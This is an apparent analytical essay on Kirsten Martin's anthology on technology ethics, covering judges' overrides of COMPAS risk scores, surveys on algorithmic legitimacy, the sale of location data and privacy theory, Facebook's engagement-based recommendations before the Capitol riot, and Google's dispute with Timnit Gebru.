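The distinction helps with a difficulty in her model. If making a program correctable shifts the burden to its users, a developer could add an override button and leave judges to take the blame. Karen Hao's article in the book is titled "When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame". The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Martin uses the term more favourably, for cases where designers keep a human involved because the decision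 is too important to leave to a program. But a judge with a few minutes per case may have no realistic chance of using the power to correct a score well. Separating the two responsibilities limits how much blame a developer can pass on. A judge who could have overridden COMPAS shares the blame for a bad sentence, but the company is still responsible for choosing to count unemployment.

In the book's reading on contestability, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan want professionals to be able to question and reshape a tool as they work with it, instead of receiving an explanation afterwards. Designers and users then share responsibility continuously, so neither can simply hand it to the other. This works best for people who use a program. Defendants do not use COMPAS, and the Houston teachers in the same chapter did not use the secret system that evaluated them. For both groups, contestability has to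 include a right to appeal the result to someone who can change it.

### What people accept as legitimate

A right of appeal also matters to public opinion. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 respondents, about companies' algorithmic decisions. Respondents read 20 to 30 short scenarios about advertisements, music, video removal, hiring or insurance claims, and rated how legitimate each decision was on a scale from −100 to +100. The researchers varied the outcome, the information used and the kind of oversight.

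When the scenario had a bad outcome, the average rating was −4 without an appeal and +18 with one. An appeal made no significant difference after a good outcome. Other safeguards did worse than the researchers expected. In the survey that added only oversight to the basic scenario, a professional overseer, an impact assessment and an annual outside audit each lowered ratings by 3 to 7 points compared with telling people only that a computer had made the decision. Using race lowered ratings the most. It reduced the average for good outcomes from +33 to −34, and an appeal raised it only to −25. This supports Martin's separate category of process mistakes, because respondents condemned an improper reason even when the person in the scenario got what they wanted.

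Waldman and Martin's companion study on government decisions, *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found more support for human oversight. The 294 respondents who were asked about algorithmic decisions rated parole lowest of five uses, at −13, and road repairs highest, at +2. Compared with notice alone, a human overseer raised the rating for parole by 19 points, more than for any other decision. That fits the threshold model but conflicts with the company surveys, where an overseer did not help. The government study did not test appeals, so it does not show whether people would have preferred the right to appeal.

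Neither study can show that a decision is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that researchers confuse legitimacy with public acceptance and neglect to ask whether anyone should have the power at all. Martin and Waldman say that they measure perceptions and do not defend the practice. Companies could still misuse the results, since an appeals process that almost never changes a decision could raise perceived legitimacy by the same 22 points as a real one.

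### Do officials correct the scores?

Judges often depart from risk scores. In the first randomised trial in real courts, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the PSA's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges' rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. The departures partly ease the fear that judges would simply obey the program, but the similar error rates mean that human review did not turn the score into better decisions.

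Judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when the state introduced a risk score, then came to rely on it less. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from the score tended to favour young defendants but led to longer sentences for Black defendants. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice (2026)* draws on their study to argue that removing bias from a score need not remove it from the decisions people make with it. In Martin's model, the power to override a score is a way to correct mistakes, but in Virginia it also let judges make mistakes of their own.

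In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a minority corrected the score well enough to do better than the algorithm. They paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges, while judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address was a weak predictor of risk. Reflection in Martin's sense therefore has to cover both the score and the judge's departures from it. A court would need to record each override and tell the judge what happened next, and even then it would learn only about the people it released.

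## Three cases Martin wrote: location advertising, Facebook and Google

In all three cases that Martin wrote for the anthology, a company largely controls what outsiders can find out about its systems. People whose phones send their location to advertisers usually don't know which companies have it, whereas a defendant with a COMPAS score at least knows who will decide the sentence.

### Location advertising

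In "Finding Consumers, No Matter Where They Hide", Martin describes a manager, Vanessa, who must decide whether her company should use location data to find customers. In the 1990s, a brand that wanted to advertise online bought a banner directly from a website. Advertisers then learned to track individuals more and more precisely. With location data, Vanessa could target people by where they may go next and who they are close to.

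The data usually comes from an app. *Don't Get Lost Finding Your Customers* (2015), a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, explains that apps pass a phone's latitude and longitude to advertising networks and data providers, which choose ads based on where the user is or tends to be. Many of these ads are sold in automated auctions. The app sends out a description of the user, often with a location and the phone's identifying number, and companies bid to show an ad. The losing bidders see the description too. Data brokers also collect location records, combine them with other information and sell the result.

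ZwillGen describes the data as nearly always anonymous. The *New York Times* report on twelve million phones, which Martin includes in the next chapter, gives good reason to doubt that. The file had no names, but the reporters could identify people from where their phones were at night and during the workday.

### Why sharing is not giving up privacy

Martin gives her students three definitions of privacy: control over your information, other people's lack of access to it, and the negotiated norms for gathering, sharing and using it. She teaches the third and asks students to find the limits of the other two.

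Martin (2015), in *Understanding Privacy Online*, argues that people don't judge privacy by whether others lack access or by whether they have control themselves. On the access view, anyone who carries a phone has given up privacy, and on the control view, a user who accepts a privacy notice has exercised control and has no further complaint. One of her examples is a Verizon service that mined customers' calls and web browsing to show other businesses where people went and what they bought. The service drew public criticism, even though someone at a basketball game wasn't hiding and Verizon could argue that its notice covered the tracking. Martin adds that the control view gives companies an incentive to disclose a practice, however outrageous, and do nothing more.

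Her alternative builds on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that the flow of information should follow the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. These norms cover the type of information, who receives it and on what conditions. A patient expects a doctor to know about an illness and keep it confidential. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and conditions have changed. A map app needs a phone's location to give directions, but selling that location to a broker breaks the norm under which the user shared it.

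Martin then explains where such norms come from by imagining a social contract. She starts with recluses who have complete privacy because they never deal with anyone. To live and work together they have to share information, so they agree who may know what and how those people may use it. They keep their privacy when they share, because the rules still apply to the information. Following the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, she says each community may make its own rules, but the rules bind people only if they consented, have a voice and can leave. A company that collects data is a party to the agreement, so it has to make sure the agreement keeps benefiting both sides.

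Any theory based on norms faces a difficulty, because companies can change what people expect. If everyone comes to assume that apps sell their location, selling it may no longer violate a norm. Martin's conditions address this, since an expectation that people formed because they had no way to refuse isn't a legitimate agreement. But then a survey of expectations can't settle whether a practice is acceptable. Martin and Nissenbaum (2019) studied those expectations directly in *What Is It About Location?*. According to Mendoza College of Business' *Consumer views on third-party uses of personal location data vary, study shows*, people's views depended on how the data was used, and they disliked companies using location to find out whether someone was voting.

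### Did users consent?

Companies that trade location data reply that users agreed to share it. *Locating the line with Location data*, a blog post by the data vendor Stirista, argues that consumers understand they are exchanging location data for apps they want. Phones ask for permission, and many let users share their location only while an app is open.

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) thinks clearer notices can't fix this argument, because nobody can learn everything relevant about later uses when they accept. Scientific American's *When Big Data Marketing Becomes Stalking* adds that people can't negotiate the terms and often don't know that anyone is collecting the data. Stirista's argument is reasonable for a shop's app that sends coupons to customers nearby, since they can see what they are getting. It is much weaker for resale, because the phone's permission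 request covers the app's use of location data but doesn't list the companies that might buy the data afterwards.

American law restricts the sale of location data but doesn't ban it nationally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can sometimes treat it as an "unfair or deceptive practice". *No Place to Hide* (Ladwig and Schwieger, 2026) is a teaching case on this question. The FTC sued the broker Kochava in 2022, claiming that its sale of precise location data was unfair. In 2024 it barred another broker, X-Mode, from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics. Many states require consent before a company uses precise location data. Maryland has banned its sale since October 2025 and Oregon since January 2026. These bans are closer to Martin's view than the consent rules are, because a user can't waive them by tapping "accept".

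### Surveillance and manipulation

In *From Big Brother to the Electronic Panopticon*, the sociologist David Lyon considers how well Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison describes electronic surveillance. Bentham's prisoners could never tell whether the guard was watching, so they had to behave as if he always was. Michel Foucault used the design as a metaphor for how modern institutions discipline people. Lyon thinks the comparison has limits. In *Surveillance Systems*, an interview with Telepolis, he said that Foucault seemed to underestimate people's resistance.

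Martin pairs Lyon's reading with the question of whether an employer should use a "trust score" based partly on where people go. The reading suits that question because an employee who knew about the score might avoid a union meeting or a clinic. The panopticon fits advertising less well, because it changes behaviour by making prisoners aware that somebody may be watching, whereas advertisers benefit when people forget about the tracking.

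Hidden tracking also creates a danger of targeted manipulation. Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice*, defines this as covertly using a particular person's vulnerabilities to steer their decision towards the manipulator's interests. The definition also requires that the two parties' interests conflict. It excludes a "last day of sale" sign, which is open and aimed at everyone. Martin keeps the definition narrow because she thinks nobody can regulate manipulation if it includes all persuasion. She regards targeted manipulation as closely related to fraud and coercion, since it also undermines the choices that are supposed to show consent in a market.

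Personal data makes people's vulnerabilities easier to find. Martin cites a report that the data broker Acxiom provided up to 3,000 facts on each of 700 million people, and a year later 10,000 facts on each of 2.5 billion. Companies can use ordinary records of shopping, browsing and movement to predict depression or addiction. She also notes that "bail bonds" was the second most expensive search term for advertisers on Google in a 2017 ranking. The price shows how much advertisers value people in trouble, but someone who searches for a bail bond has openly revealed the need, so an ad in reply needn't be manipulative. Her statement that Facebook let advertisers target "psychologically vulnerable" teenagers would be a clearer example, but Facebook denied in 2017 that it offered tools to target people by their emotional state.

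Because victims can't see the tactic, Martin would regulate any company that knows people's weaknesses and can reach them as they make decisions, without waiting for proof of manipulation in each case. Data companies that have no relationship with consumers would face annual outside audits, and websites would be responsible for the trackers they allow. Companies could object that this burdens businesses that have manipulated nobody. Martin replies that the law already requires people who learn someone's weaknesses in certain other relationships, such as those with professional duties, to act in that person's interest. It is harder to say what "aligned" interests would mean in advertising, where every seller wants a higher price than the buyer does. An auditor would probably need a narrower test, such as whether a network lets advertisers select people by a predicted illness.

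### Facebook and the choice of engagement

The Facebook case, "Recommending an Insurrection", is about how the company decides what to show people. Martin thinks these recommendations matter more than banning a famous account, even though bans make headlines. Facebook judged its recommendations by engagement, meaning how much people click, comment and share. She argues that this was a conscious choice and that the most engaging content was not always the best.

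Facebook limited which content and groups it recommended before the 2020 American election, then relaxed the safeguards after the polls closed. In Notre Dame Stories, Martin says that the company "thought the election was over" and that it knew its algorithms were recommending hate groups but didn't stop because the material got so much engagement. Poche (2021) reports in *Algorithms and Insurrection* that Facebook's own research had found that two-thirds of the people who joined extremist groups did so after a recommendation. Some of them might have found the groups anyway.

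Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress in October 2020 that the company had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) found that it hadn't. Facebook repeated the promise on 11 January 2021, five days after rioters stormed the Capitol. That April, an internal report concluded that Facebook had failed to stop a movement that used the platform to discredit the election and encourage violence.

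Facebook replied that the report wasn't a definitive review, but accepted that the company hadn't caught everything. Nick Clegg, who ran its global affairs, had given a fuller defence that March in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He argued that users shape their own feeds through their choices, and that Facebook has no commercial reason to promote sensational material because advertisers don't want to appear beside it.

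Martin agrees that users dislike too much of this material and says that people eventually leave an unmoderated platform. But a company can gain from a good deal of bad content before they do. Her best evidence that Facebook made a choice concerns "super users", people who posted constantly and tended to post more hate speech. Facebook's engineers proposed changing the algorithm to promote them less. Leaked documents show that the policy staff overruled the engineers for fear of losing engagement and being accused of political bias, as many super users were far-right groups. Clegg's point about users' choices doesn't explain that decision, because Facebook's own staff made it after seeing an alternative.

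### Whom should the company serve?

Whether the policy staff chose wrongly depends on what a company is for. Milton Friedman, whose essay Martin assigns in her course, argued in 1970 that executives work for the owners and should follow their wishes. In a passage Walker quotes in *What is the purpose of the corporation*, Friedman says those wishes will generally be "to make as much money as possible" within the rules of law and ethical custom. A manager could use this argument to defend pursuing engagement, since more engagement sells more advertising.

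The defence is weaker for Facebook than for most companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he could have told his managers to accept lower profits without losing his job. Pursuing engagement was therefore a choice, even on Friedman's theory. Friedman also expects managers to follow ethical custom, so one could argue that knowingly recommending hate groups broke the rules.

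The law professor Lynn Stout disputed the idea that American law requires companies to maximise shareholders' returns. Martin explains that the idea comes mainly from cases about companies being broken up and sold, when directors do have to put shareholders first. *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, a law review article, also finds that existing law gives managers "ample discretion" to consider other people's interests while the company is running. So Facebook's managers could lawfully have accepted the engineers' proposal, but the law didn't require them to.

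R. Edward Freeman tells managers to create value for all stakeholders, meaning everyone who affects the company or is affected by it. For Facebook these include ordinary users, advertisers, super users and the police officers at the Capitol, whom engagement figures leave out. The theory doesn't specify how to weigh a super user's reach against an officer's safety. Phillips, Barney and colleagues, including Freeman, admit in the chapter *Stakeholder Theory* that even the theory's boundaries are contentious. The lack of a rule for weighing interests matters little here, because few people would put a troll's reach ahead of someone's physical safety. It would matter more for a post that some users find hateful and others consider ordinary politics.

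The economist Robert Frank argues that responsible companies can do well in a competitive market. If others can see that a company is trustworthy, it attracts employees, customers and suppliers who share its values, and they commit sooner and ask for fewer safeguards. This gives Facebook a selfish reason to behave well, but only when others can see how it behaves. Users can't see what Facebook recommends to other people, so for months it could take credit for its promise about political groups without keeping it. The Markup had to gather data from a panel of users to discover this.

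### What the feed experiments test

Researchers have tested whether feeds change people's politics, which is a separate question from whether engagement was the right measure. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced the usual feed of some consenting users with one that showed the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that after three months the change had no significant effect on polarisation or other key political attitudes, though users spent much less time on the platform.

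The result is weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary feed than it looks. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook's emergency measures reduced the unreliable news in the standard feed for part of the experiment. During that time, the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less unreliable news than usual.

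Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched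 off. That may help to explain the 2020 result, since those researchers also switched off an algorithm that people had used for years.

None of these experiments tested recommendations to join groups, which are central to Martin's case, or whether anyone became violent, so they can't settle how far Facebook contributed to the riot. They also can't refute her claim that engagement was a choice, which would be true even if the feed changed nobody's mind. The 2020 experiment gives that claim some support by showing that Facebook could order posts another way and that users spent less time on it when it did.

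### Google and research into its own systems

Meta agreed to the 2020 experiments but could have refused. The Google case, "Google Research: Who Is Responsible for Ethics of AI?", is about a company's power to refuse such research. Martin describes companies that don't want to examine the moral effects of their own programs and restrict others' research on them. She asks students whether Google should filter research that uses its data and systems, and whether its decision should depend on the findings.

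The best-known dispute of this kind at Google ended with Timnit Gebru's departure in December 2020. Martin doesn't mention her in the case summary or the questions for students, so it isn't certain how much of the case is about her. Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they learn from text. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes a video meeting in late November at which Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

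Gebru says Google fired her for objecting to a secret review of the paper. She offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would arrange to leave later. She also emailed a group of colleagues to complain about how Google treated women and minorities.

Google said she resigned. Managers said they had accepted her offer to leave and ended her employment immediately because of the email to colleagues. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that she had submitted the paper for review only a day before it was due and had ignored relevant work, such as newer methods that use less energy. According to Android Central's *Google's latest AI ethics controversy is a product of its own hubris*, Google said it needed 14 working days to approve anything employees publish under its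 name.

A company has fair reasons to review such papers, since they can reveal trade secrets or misstate facts about its products. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. If Google applied a stricter standard to a paper because it criticised an important product, it was filtering findings. If the paper did omit important work, the usual remedy was to ask for a revision, and the conference's reviewers could also have judged whether the omissions mattered. Deciding how much evidence of harm is enough to publish is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described, and Google had a financial interest in the answer.

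In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, describe this as an attempt to stabilise the teams after months of chaos. Google still controlled what its researchers could publish. Ebell et al., in *Towards Intellectual Freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community*, cite the dispute in arguing that people who do this research should be protected. In her course, Martin looks to the pharmaceutical industry for alternatives. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, but American law makes them register many of those trials and report the results, which makes unfavourable results harder to hide.

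Outside scrutiny of AI developers had grown by December 2026, though much of it was voluntary or had not yet begun. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported a White House announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits like these would make it harder for a company to hide a safety failure. They are less suited to answering whether companies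 should keep building larger language models at all, as Gebru and her co-authors asked.
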